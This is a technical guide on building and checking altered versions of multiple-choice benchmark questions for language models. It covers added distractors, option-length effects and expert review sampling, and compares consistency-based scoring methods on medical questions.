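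Other researchers have changed the number of options while keeping the questions fixed. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) describes a test that added city names to the answer options of biology questions, so a list might contain both "Pleural" and "Kyoto". Going from four options to ten lowered accuracy by 9% to 13% of its original value. Because city names are easy to reject, this suggests that longer lists lower accuracy even without tempting distractors, although meaningless filler had little effect on some older models.

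For comparison, GPT-4o lost 18% of its original score between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and Gemma-7B lost 46%. This comparison is very rough because the questions and models are different, and real distractors are more tempting than an option like Kyoto. Still, the weaker models in particular probably lost much of their accuracy because the questions were harder.

The effect of the number of options also depends on the task. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-4o and the Llama models did about equally well with 5 and 11 options on school arithmetic problems. A model that can calculate the answer only has to find it in the list, so extra wrong numbers matter little. On bAbI, which tests simple inferences from short stories, every model's accuracy differed significantly between the two list lengths and was usually higher with 5 options.

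Much longer lists cause larger problems. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tests models with up to 160 options and reports that accuracy falls steadily as the list grows, in tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to MMLU-Pro questions. Familiarity with the number of options may also affect accuracy. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), researchers trained two models on MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of options, and accuracy was usually highest when the test had the same number of options as the training, or close to it.

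### A newer model with five and ten options

In a more recent comparison using his Turkish questions, Bayram tested GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, on 981 questions in both their original five-option form and the ten-option form with borrowed distractors. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. With ten options, the model missed 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five, and on 102 of them it chose a borrowed option.

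The losses from borrowed distractors were concentrated on negative questions, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?", so the distractors may be less effective than they first appear. In this example, the original distractors are all mammals and the key might be "shark". Borrowing "eagle" from another question in the same section would give the item two correct answers. A simple keyword rule flagged 250 of the 981 questions as negative.

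| Questions | Number | Five options | Ten options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as negative | 250 | 88.4% | 64.0% | −24.4 |
| All others | 731 | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |

Flagged questions make up a quarter of the set but account for 61 of the net 104 answers lost. The 5.9-point fall on unflagged questions is a better estimate of the effect of longer option lists. Even that may be too high, because positive questions can also gain a second correct answer and the options also changed position.

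Two people also reviewed 200 questions from the full set. One judged both the marked answer and a borrowed option defensible in 43 of them, and the other in 15. The sample deliberately included many negative questions, and adjusting for that gives rates of 15.6% and 6.3% for the whole set. The true rate is uncertain because the second reviewer left 25 questions unresolved, neither reviewer was an expert in all the subjects, and Bayram couldn't rule out that they had used AI tools. But it's clearly too high to treat every borrowed option as wrong.

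The model that selected the options was told to avoid alternative correct answers, but it also had to choose exactly five, however poor the candidates were. Bayram recommends accepting fewer additions, or rejecting the question, when there aren't five good ones. This also makes sense for generated distractors, because a writer with a fixed target of ten options has to continue after running out of good ideas.

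### Adding a second correct answer

Some testers add correct options on purpose. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) adds an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 MMLU-Pro questions. In 3,718 of them, X is the original answer and Y is a second correct answer written by GPT-4o, so the combined option becomes the key. In another 2,124, X is correct and Y is wrong, and in the remaining 2,029 both are wrong. The key stays the same in both of these groups.

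One of their examples asks which number multiplied by 4 equals 36. The original answer is 9. The new version adds the options "36/4" and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct", and the latter is now marked correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview chose the combined option, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B chose 9.

Those four models gave the same true answer as before and got no credit for it. The key was changed on purpose, so answer consistency required them to switch. But 9 is still the number that gives 36 when multiplied by 4. The item has three true options, and only the most complete one is scored as correct. To choose it, a model has to recognize that 36/4 equals 9 and also assume that the tester wants the combined option. A model may fail because it misses either step, and the second depends on a convention of test-taking rather than on arithmetic.

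A computer science example shows how second answers depend on judgement. The question asks for the disadvantage of grid search, a method that tunes a program by trying every combination of settings. The combined option joins the statements that the method is rather slow for multiple linear regression and that it takes a lot of computation on large datasets. Five of the six models chose only the statement about large datasets. They may have failed to identify the other statement as also true, or rejected it as a poor description of the disadvantage.

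The 4,153 questions with a false pair test plain consistency, because the added option is another distractor. Every model did worse on the true pairs than on either kind of false pair. The two groups need to be reported separately, because an average over both mixes how well models keep a correct answer with how readily they change one.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues propose the *correct pair identification ratio*, which divides the number of true pairs a model chose by the number of false pairs it chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio, 10.26, and Llama 3.1 405B the lowest, 2.80. However, a model can score high while choosing very few pairs. If it chose only ten of the 3,718 true pairs and one false pair, its ratio would be 10, almost as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The tester therefore also needs to know what share of the true pairs the model found.

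Excluding o1-preview, the overall losses in accuracy ranged from 8.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 14.3 for GPT-4o. The reported average loss of 7.5 points for o1-preview can't be right, because it lost at least 7.7 points in each of the 14 subjects. Its losses average 13.3 points across the 13 subjects other than computer science, where the reported loss of 67.9 is an obvious misprint. The detailed results therefore don't support the claim that o1-preview was least affected by the new format.

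### Making an option longer

A model may choose an option because it looks different from the others. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the length of the options. The researchers had GPT-4o write longer versions of all four options without hinting at the correct answer, then replaced only one option with its longer version. In a question about the capital of France, for instance, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine", or "Berlin" gains a similar description.

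The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the models had no special training to reason before answering.

| Model | One wrong option longer | Original | Correct option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3 | 60.3 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.6 | 73.7 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6 | 85.4 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 65.5 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.6 | 78.8 | 93.6 |
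| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

The smallest model's score ranged from 36% to 89% depending on which option had the extra words. GPT-4o's scores varied much less, from 95.5% to 97.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues controlled the length of the rewritten option. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 70.0% when the correct option had up to 10 words, to 75.3% when it had 10 to 20, and to 84.0% when it had at least 20. Lengthening a wrong option had a smaller and less regular effect, with accuracy between 60.7% and 64.5%.

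A preference for the odd one out explains the results better than a preference for length alone. If the models simply preferred long options, lengthening all three wrong options should lower their scores at least as much as lengthening one. But with all three lengthened, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8%, close to its original result, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. In that version, the correct option stands out because it is the only short one.

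The extra words may also have hinted at the correct answer. GPT-4o saw that answer when it rewrote the options, and although the prompt told it not to give hints, a model that knows the answer may use more confident or more relevant wording for the correct option. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 rewritten questions by hand and found a problem in only one, but a reader could easily miss a subtle difference in tone. Having a model rewrite each option without seeing the question or the answer would be a stronger safeguard.

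These models all date from 2024, and the strongest was already the least affected. Bayram's data provide some indirect evidence about GPT-6 Astra. He ranked the nine wrong options in each question by length, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, so random choices would average 0.5. The wrong options the model chose averaged 0.528, which is only a slight lean towards longer ones. This doesn't measure how the model would respond if a single option stood out.

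Bayram's borrowed options average 18 characters, compared with 24 for the original ones, so a test-taker could do slightly better than chance by avoiding short options. A writer can reduce this cue by making each new distractor about as long as an existing option.

### When the writer also takes the test

A language model that writes distractors may have an advantage when it later answers the questions, because it has already treated those options as wrong and may do so again. Its mistakes can also help it. Suppose a model miscalculates 36/4 and adds it as a distractor for the question whose answer is 9. When it takes the test, it may make the same error and choose 9, while a model that divides correctly finds two right answers and may pick the one that earns no credit.

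The effect could also go the other way. A model asked for plausible wrong answers may write the ones that it is likely to choose over the right answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues write that GPT-4-Turbo gained no advantage from having written the MMLU-Pro options, but they give no figures. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that GPT-4o had no advantage on MMLU-Pro+ because other models beat it. This doesn't follow, since a model can gain a few points and still lose to a stronger one. GPT-4o's accuracy did fall more than that of most other models, which counts against a large advantage. But nobody knows how far it would have fallen on questions that another model had modified.

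Huynh and colleagues tested for this effect directly. If Qwen models recognized and avoided distractors from their own family, the human-written distractor should have attracted a larger share of their errors than of other models' errors. It attracted 21.0% of the Qwen models' errors and 22.9% of the other models'. This is good evidence against simple avoidance in these video questions. It doesn't rule out other advantages, because the comparison covers only how the errors were distributed, not how many there were.

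Outside multiple choice, the evidence is mixed. *Silencer* (2025) calls the distortion in a model's score on a benchmark it generated *self-bias*, and attributes it to several causes. In *RankJudge* (2026), 21 models judged pairs of conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as their writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. By contrast, the ranking of six models on programming problems in *UniCode* (2025) hardly changed when a different model wrote the problems, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.984.

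Programming problems may be less vulnerable because a program can run the solution and check its output. A distractor's quality depends more on the writer's judgement, so the *RankJudge* result is a reason for caution. However, judging a conversation is a different task from choosing an answer.

A tester can measure a model's advantage on distractors it wrote by having two models write distractors for the same questions and then testing both models on both sets. Suppose that model A scores 80% with its own distractors and 76% with model B's, while B scores 75% with its own and 74% with A's. The combined advantage is (80 − 76) + (75 − 74) = 5 points. If one set is harder for both models by the same amount, that difference cancels out.

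Testers can also give the writing model less freedom. For the video questions in *SOMA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed question templates, and rules derived both the correct answers and the distractors from existing annotations. Four models, including Gemini, then tried to answer without seeing the video, and the researchers removed the questions that Gemini and at least one other model got right. This filter makes the test harder for Gemini in particular, so it could overcorrect. If testers used distractors from several unrelated models and reported scores separately for each model's distractors, any remaining bias would be visible.

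## Generating variants automatically and checking them by hand

A thousand questions can produce tens of thousands of variants, too many for one person to write by hand. Testers can use a rule-based program, a language model, or paid writers to produce them. Each method leads to different kinds of mistakes, so each needs different checks.

### Rules, language models and human writers

| Route | Cost | Coverage | Typical fault |
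|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing to generate | Reordering, deleting and adding stock options such as "none of the above" (NOTA) | Copies a mistake in the original into its variants |
| Language model | A few cents per question | Any alteration, including new wrong answers | Writes a second correct answer |
| Human writers | Minutes of paid time per variant | Any alteration | Weak distractors, and errors outside the writer's expertise |

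The program that Cavalin and colleagues use only moves or deletes answer options or adds standard ones, so it can't introduce a false statement about planets. Almost all the expense comes from running the tested models on the variants. But the program can't generate a new distractor such as Uranus, and it doesn't detect errors in the original question.

A language model can cheaply suggest answer options such as Uranus. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues had a model reword 1,221 MMLU questions and then changed their format by rule. Producing the altered questions cost $41.79 at 2024 prices, or about 3.4 cents each.

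The main risk is that a new distractor may also be correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to find flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks. The judges flagged correct distractors in 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions, even though experts had reviewed MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but a model-written distractor, "does not change", means the same thing.

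Those percentages are rough. Experts who checked MMLU by hand estimated that about 6.5% of its questions have a fault of any kind, so the judges probably flag too many. A ten-option list also gives them more options to flag. Still, the increase fits what MMLU-Pro's reviewers found when they checked the model's distractors.

In the same audit, questions from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those from crowdworkers or programs. Among the other benchmarks, the one that experts wrote with help from language models had the fewest flaws. But writing by hand is slow. At five minutes each, writing the 33,098 variants that the IBM rules produce from MedQA would take about 2,760 hours.

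These methods work well together. A program can reorder and delete options, a language model can draft new distractors, and people can focus on checking the variants.

### Faults inherited from the original questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) measured how many faults testers inherit when they build variants from a popular benchmark. Fourteen experts re-annotated 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, checking the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of the resulting 5,700 questions, called MMLU-Redux, had a fault. After adjusting for the different sizes of the subjects, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

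The table lists their five types of fault and what happens when a program makes variants of such a question.

| Fault | Example or cause in MMLU | Effect on variants made by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without giving it | Every variant is unclear |
| Unclear options | Part of a chemistry question became option A, and option D was lost | A shuffle moves part of the question into the middle of the list |
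| No correct answer | Someone may have dropped the correct option when cutting five options to four | NOTA is correct wherever the program adds it as a distractor |
| Several correct answers | A logic question accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but not F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same | Variants that keep both options have two right answers |
| Wrong answer marked | The source gives B, but MMLU gives C | The program protects the wrong option in every variant |

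A wrong answer key is the most damaging error. Suppose the answer sheet for the five-option planet item lists Saturn. The program then keeps Saturn in all 26 variants and treats Jupiter as a distractor. A model that answers correctly chooses Jupiter in the 12 variants that include it and NOTA in the eight that include NOTA but not Jupiter, and it gets no credit for any of these. It can earn credit only on the six remaining pairs, such as Mars and Saturn, by choosing Saturn, so it scores at most 6 out of 26.

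In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, most commonly a wrong answer key. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the virology questions as published, and between 86% and 93% on those that the experts found sound.

When rules generate the variants, an expert's time is best spent checking the original questions. For each question, the expert confirms that the marked answer is fully correct, that every distractor is wrong, that the stem makes sense without the options, and that no option refers to another. If all four conditions hold and the program works, all 26 variants are valid. For MedQA, the expert reads 1,273 questions instead of 33,098 variants.

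### A checking pipeline

A tester can combine cheap automatic checks with a limited amount of expert time as follows:

1. Screen the originals. Correct or remove questions with a doubtful answer key, options that refer to one another, or a stem that depends on its options. If the alteration removes the correct answer, also leave out questions that ask for the best or most likely answer.
2. Generate the variants. For each one, record the original question, the alteration, the new answer key, and the model and prompt that produced any new text.
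3. Run mechanical checks. A program can confirm that each variant has the right number of options and exactly one marked answer, that no two options are identical or numerically equal, that a shuffle really changed the order, and that the correct answer appears about equally often in each position.
4. Have a different model solve each variant without seeing the answer key. Then ask it to criticize the variant by judging every option separately and saying whether a knowledgeable person could defend it.
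5. Send experts every variant on which the model disagrees with the answer key or finds more than one defensible option. Add a random sample of the variants that the model accepted.
6. Record each rejection with its reason, and report the number of rejections by subject and type of alteration.

The mechanical checks would detect that "9" and "36/4" are equal, but not that "zero" and "does not change" mean the same thing. The model in step 4 therefore has to judge each option instead of only picking an answer.

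The random sample in step 5 catches mistakes that the checking model shares with the answer key. Gema and colleagues found that some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest the models had memorized the published answers, including wrong ones. A model's agreement with the key is therefore weak evidence that the key is right.

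Testers can also use the sample to estimate how many faulty variants remain. Suppose the checking model disputes 800 of 10,000 variants and experts reject 150 of these. The experts also check a sample of 300 from the 9,200 accepted variants and find three faulty, or 1%. About 92 of the accepted variants are then probably faulty, so the full set had about 242 faulty variants, of which the experts would have found only 150 without the sample. Removing the 153 known ones leaves about 89, or 0.9% of the remaining variants.

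The rejection record matters because rejections can change what the test measures. For example, Tam and colleagues' screening kept a larger share of the science questions than of the social-science ones, so the accepted questions give more weight to science than the original test did.

### How well automatic checks work

Published prompts for judging variants are useful starting points, but researchers have tested them much less than the models they help to evaluate.

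In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to detect whether a model has trained on reworded test questions. They created such questions by having GPT-4o change the names, settings, numbers and sentence order of existing problems. Under a rejection prompt, the model then had to answer "no" unless the new version was logically correct, free of obvious errors and logically equivalent to the original, with the same "core solution space". In a further filter, GPT-4o checked that the information was unchanged and assessed the quality of the solution.

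Rejecting a variant for a single failure is sensible, but GPT-4o wrote the variants, supplied answers and judged the results, so it could make the same mistake at each step. Liang and colleagues don't report how many faulty variants the filter caught or missed.

One of their own examples shouldn't have passed. In the original problem, five real numbers add up to 8 and their squares add up to 16, and the task is to find the largest possible value of one of them, which is 3.2. In the variant, the numbers add up to 10 and their squares to 20. The average is then 2 and the average square is 4, which is possible only if all five numbers equal 2. The variant has a correct answer, but there is nothing left to maximize, so it doesn't test the same reasoning.

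The scoring prompt in PertEval produces more informative output. It asks for a score from 1 to 5 and a description of the variant's strengths and weaknesses. A score of 4 means acceptable with minor flaws. The judge applies four standards:

- The variant keeps the same information, including names, logic and equations.
- A person would reason in the same way to answer it.
- The correct answer means the same as before.
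- The question is clear.

These standards suit key-preserving variants. If "none of the above" replaces Jupiter, the meaning of the correct answer changes, so a judge who applied the standards literally would reject a valid variant. For key-changing variants, the judge should be prompted to check whether the new answer is the intended one.

Li and colleagues tested their alterations on ten questions from each of four MMLU subjects. For comparison, they altered the same questions with PromptAttack, a method designed to mislead models. Together, the two methods gave 80 pairs of original and altered questions. Eight people worked in four groups, and each group gave every pair one score. Three language models also scored the pairs. The table shows the range of average scores across the groups and across the models.

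| Subject | PromptAttack, people | PromptAttack, models | PertEval, people | PertEval, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 2.3–3.9 | 3.2–3.6 | 3.6–3.9 | 3.8–4.0 |
| World history | 2.2–2.8 | 3.2–3.7 | 3.7–4.3 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Professional psychology | 1.3–2.8 | 3.7–3.9 | 4.3–4.7 | 4.0–4.4 |
| Professional medicine | 1.6–3.6 | 4.1–4.3 | 4.2–4.6 | 4.0–4.4 |

People rated the PertEval questions acceptable on average in psychology and medicine, but not in mathematics, where small changes in wording or notation can alter a problem. More worryingly, the models gave PertEval and PromptAttack about the same scores in medicine, where people clearly preferred PertEval. A tester who relied on the models alone would have accepted medical questions that people considered poor.

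The averages can also hide serious faults. If nine of ten questions score 5 and the tenth scores 1, the average is 4.6, as high as any group's score for medicine. A tester deciding whether to use a set of variants also needs to know how many failed.

PertEval also checked its alterations on "mastered" questions, which all the models in a group had answered correctly. If an alteration leaves the required knowledge unchanged, a strong model's accuracy on these questions should stay about the same. Rewording lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, but putting the options before the question, which changes none of the content, lowered it by 11.5 points in world history. The check therefore can't distinguish an invalid variant from a valid one that is harder for the model. It also covers only easy questions.

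Newer models are better at finding faults, but still unreliable. The best method in the 2024 MMLU study gave Claude 3 Opus relevant passages from Wikipedia. It caught 83% of the faulty questions, but its scores imply that most of its flags, perhaps five out of six, were false alarms.

Balepur and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 other models against human judgements on 19 rules for writing questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

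κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching judgements and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.53 on benchmark questions but only 0.33 on questions from university exams, and GPT-5 scored 0.50 and 0.30. Gemini's judgements on the exam questions were right 86% of the time, but flaws were so rare that a judge that never reported one would have been right 93% of the time.

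Running a separate prompt for each rule takes 19 model calls per question. To save money, Balepur and colleagues suggest Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs about a quarter as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a kappa of 0.47. A tester who only wants to check altered options can keep just the rules on correct answers, plausible distractors and unintended clues.

Questions repaired by a model still need checking. Balepur and colleagues gave flawed TruthfulQA questions, along with a list of the questions' flaws, to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to rewrite. According to the judges, the share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. A repaired variant should therefore go through the pipeline again, starting with the mechanical checks.

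### Discarding variants that models get wrong

Deleting every variant that the checking model answers incorrectly would bias the test, although it would remove faults and be simpler than using experts.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 variants are faulty, and the checking model answers 90% of the 980 valid ones correctly. Deleting every variant it answers incorrectly removes 98 valid variants and perhaps 16 faulty ones. The share of faulty variants falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but about 86% of the deleted variants were valid.

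The checking model would now score 100% if it gave the same answers again. The deletions may also raise other models' scores. Suppose two other models each answer 90% of the valid variants correctly. One makes half its errors on the same variants as the checking model, perhaps because they had similar training, so it scores 94% on the valid variants that remain. The other model's errors are unrelated to the checking model's, so it still scores 90%, even though the two models are equally accurate on the full set of valid variants.

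Deleting the variants a model gets wrong distorts a consistency test even more, because those variants may be the evidence of inconsistency. If a model chooses Jupiter in most lists but Saturn whenever NOTA is present, only the variants on which it chooses Jupiter will remain.

Filtering questions by a model's judgement of their quality is less direct but can have a similar effect. When Balepur and colleagues kept only questions with fewer than two writing flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The changes in rank were larger than random subsets of the same size would explain, and the researchers attribute them to the flaws. But Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most with the human labels overall, so it probably did much of the judging. If a judge is more likely to criticize questions that confuse it, removing those questions would raise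 its score.

A wrong answer from a model should therefore prompt an expert to review the variant, not remove it automatically. The expert should decide without knowing what the model chose, and the review list should include some accepted variants so that the expert can't assume every item is suspect. The tester can then report scores before and after the removals to show how much the filtering changed them.

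### How many faults a sample can miss

A small fault rate can affect many questions when each has 26 variants. If 2% of variants are faulty and the faults are independent, the chance that all 26 are valid is 0.98²⁶, or 59%, so 41% of questions would have at least one faulty variant. If a model loses a mark for each faulty variant, it would get full marks on only 59% of the questions even if it knew every answer.

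In practice, faults tend to cluster in the same questions. A wrong answer key spoils all or most variants of a question, and a best-answer question may be faulty in every variant where NOTA is the marked answer. With 26 variants per question and a 2% fault rate per variant, 2% of questions would be affected if each question's variants were either all faulty or all valid, and 52% (26 × 2%) if no question had more than one faulty variant. The fault rate per variant is therefore not enough to estimate how many questions are affected.

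Suppose an expert checks 300 random variants and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the fault rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. But if each question has 26 variants and faults are independent, a 1% fault rate could still affect 23% of questions, because 1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.23.

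If the expert finds six faults among the 300, the best estimate of the fault rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. If faults are independent, between 17% and 68% of questions have at least one faulty variant. A tester who wants to report how many questions a model answers correctly in every form needs a more precise estimate.

It helps to sample whole questions and check all their variants. If 59 randomly chosen questions have no faulty variant, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all questions have one, however the faults cluster. The expert has to check 1,534 variants but can judge the options of one question together, which is much faster than reading 1,534 unrelated lists.

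Rare or risky alterations need their own samples. If a tester spreads 300 checks evenly over seven kinds of variant, each kind gets about 43. Finding no faults in those 43 only rules out a fault rate above about 7%.

### Reviewers' expertise, agreement and fatigue

A reviewer without the relevant knowledge will miss the most important faults, such as a distractor that only a specialist would recognize as correct. Balepur and colleagues avoided crowdworkers because an earlier study found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts on 25% of judgements about question quality. Even experts sometimes need to look things up. The reviewers had to consult outside sources for almost every question in the "global facts" subject of MMLU, and the sources sometimes conflicted.

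Agreement among experts depends on the subject. The MMLU reviewers' agreement on whether a question had a fault reached a kappa of 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. In subjects where agreement is this low, a single reviewer's approval isn't enough for an important test.

Raw agreement is misleading when faults are rare. Two reviewers who each reject 2% of variants at random will agree on about 96% of them because they both accept nearly everything, but their kappa is zero. Reviewers can also differ widely in how strict they are, as the two who checked Bayram's Turkish questions did.

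When two experts disagree about a variant, a third can decide. But if the experts can't agree on the right option after discussing it, the variant doesn't have a single correct answer and the tester should drop it.

People checking variants are especially likely to tire because the variants are so similar. Someone who has read the same stem 20 times is unlikely to read the next list of options carefully. Showing each question once, with all its original and new options, avoids most of the repetition. In the PertEval study, two people split each group's 80 pairs, so nobody scored more than 40.

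A tester can measure how many faults reviewers miss by planting variants with known faults. Suppose a reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted faults, or 70%. If the reviewer finds no real faults in 300 variants, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1.4%, instead of the 1% it would be if the reviewer caught every fault. At that limit, up to 31% of questions could be affected if the faults are independent. If the reviewer catches fewer planted faults late in a session than early in it, the sessions are too long.

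### When to review everything

Full review is easiest to justify for a small set that many people will use. It also makes sense when models' scores are close. If two models score 96% and 97%, a 2% fault rate could account for the gap. A few more faults are acceptable when models differ by 20 points, provided the faults don't favor one model.

The amount of checking needed depends just as much on the type of alteration. For variants made by rule, a full review means checking the original questions, which takes about 64 hours for MedQA at three minutes per question. Variants that replace the correct answer with NOTA need closer attention, because the clinician who worked with Bedi and colleagues rejected about a third of them. With that many faults, someone has to check every such variant rather than a sample.

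The table lists suggested minimum levels of checking for three uses: an exploratory test whose results stay within a team, a published comparison of models, and a decision with serious consequences, such as whether to use a model in a hospital. The mechanical checks also apply to all three.

| Alteration | Exploratory test | Published comparison | Serious decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder options or remove distractors | No further checks | Start from expert-checked questions, or check a random sample of originals | An expert checks every original |
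| Add NOTA as a distractor | Leave out questions where a better answer may exist off the list | A second model checks every variant; experts review disputes and a random sample | An expert checks every original, including possible answers off the list |
| Replace the correct answer with NOTA | Leave out best-answer questions; a second model checks the rest | An expert checks every variant | Two experts check every variant |
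| Add new distractors | A second model judges every option | Experts review disputes and a random sample of whole questions | Two experts check every new distractor |
| Add a second correct answer | A second model judges every option | An expert checks every variant | Two experts check every variant, and the prompt explains how to answer when several options are true |

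## Scoring consistency across variants and reading the score

Once a model has answered all the variants, the results form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each variant. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn this grid into a single score. These scores can rank the same models differently, and some of them change for reasons that have little to do with consistency.

### Eight scores from the same answers

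Suppose a model answers five items, each in its original form and in four key-preserving variants. On item 5, it chooses the same wrong option every time.

| Item | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | right | right | right | wrong | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 0.4 |
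| 4 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.0 |

Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model gets form *j* of item *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. If each item has *m* forms, including the original, the share in the last column is

*r*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ₁ + *x*ᵢ₂ + … + *x*ᵢₘ)/*m*

| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| MCQA | Share of items with the original right | 0.60 |
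| MCQA+ | Average of *r*ᵢ over all items | 0.56 |
| Majority voting (MV) | Share of items with *r*ᵢ > 0.5 | 0.60 |
| BMCA(*c*) | Share of items with *r*ᵢ ≥ *c* | 0.40 for *c* = 0.8; 0.20 for *c* = 1.0 |
| CI | 1 − (MCQA − BMCA(1.0)) | 0.60 |
| CoRA | MCQA × CI | 0.36 |
| ReAcc | Share of items with every form right | 0.20 |
| ReCon | Share of items with the same answer in every form | 0.40 |

MCQA is ordinary accuracy. Cavalin and colleagues took MCQA+ and majority voting from earlier work and added three scores: bare-minimum-consistency accuracy (BMCA), the consistency index (CI) and consistency-rebalanced accuracy (CoRA). ReAcc and ReCon come from ReMedQA, the medical benchmark by Cocchieri and colleagues.

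MCQA and majority voting are both 0.60 here, but they count different items as correct. Item 3 counts towards MCQA because the model happened to get the original question right. Item 4 counts only towards majority voting, because the original was one of the two versions the model got wrong.

BMCA(1.0) and ReAcc are two names for the all-correct score. ReCon also counts items like item 5, on which the model gives the same wrong answer throughout, so it exceeds ReAcc by the share of such items. When "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces the key, ReCon treats choosing NOTA as the same answer as choosing the key in other variants.

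### The IBM results on medical questions

Cavalin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models with extra medical training on 1,273 MedQA questions, each in 26 forms.

| Model | MCQA | MCQA+ | MV | BMCA(1.0) | CI | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
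| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

GPT-4o's score falls from 0.85 to 0.74 when CoRA replaces plain accuracy, and MedLlama3's falls from 0.74 to 0.32. MedLlama3 is a point ahead of BioMedical Llama3 on the original questions but behind it on every score that uses the variants, so someone choosing between the two on plain accuracy would probably pick the worse model.

The all-correct score gets so much weight because a model that is guessing will almost never be right 26 times in a row. Cavalin and colleagues go further and treat it as the share of questions on which a model shows real knowledge. They calculate that a model needs a success rate of about 0.9999 per attempt to be practically certain of getting ten out of ten. But a model with a success rate of 0.9 will still get ten out of ten on 35% of items, so a perfect score on an item doesn't prove that the model would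 always get it right.

### Easier variants raise the average

BioMistral answered 38% of the original questions and 58% of all the variants correctly. The higher score doesn't reflect greater knowledge. Many variants have fewer answer options, so random guessing gets a third of all the variants right, compared with a fifth of the originals.

Cavalin and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the ten five-option forms. BioMistral's average fell to 0.43, so most of its apparent gain had come from the shorter lists.

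MedLlama3 averaged 0.69 over all 26 forms but only 0.62 over the ten with as many options as the original, so the shorter lists had raised its overall average. The original is one of those ten, so its average on the other nine must be about 0.61, or 13 points below its score on the original questions. Those nine differ from the original only in the order of the options or in having NOTA in place of a distractor. The drop could come from the model having memorized the positions of the published answers, or from it being easily confused by NOTA.

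Majority voting is less sensitive to guessing, since a random guesser gets more than half of the 26 forms right on only about 2% of items. The weakness of majority voting is that it scores an item with 14 right answers out of 26 the same as an item with 26.

### More variants lower the all-correct score

A model that answers each variant of an item correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets every variant right on 90% of items when each item has ten variants, and on 77% when each has 26. The all-correct score therefore falls as variants are added, even if the model's reliability stays the same. Faulty variants also lower the score without any change in the model's reliability.

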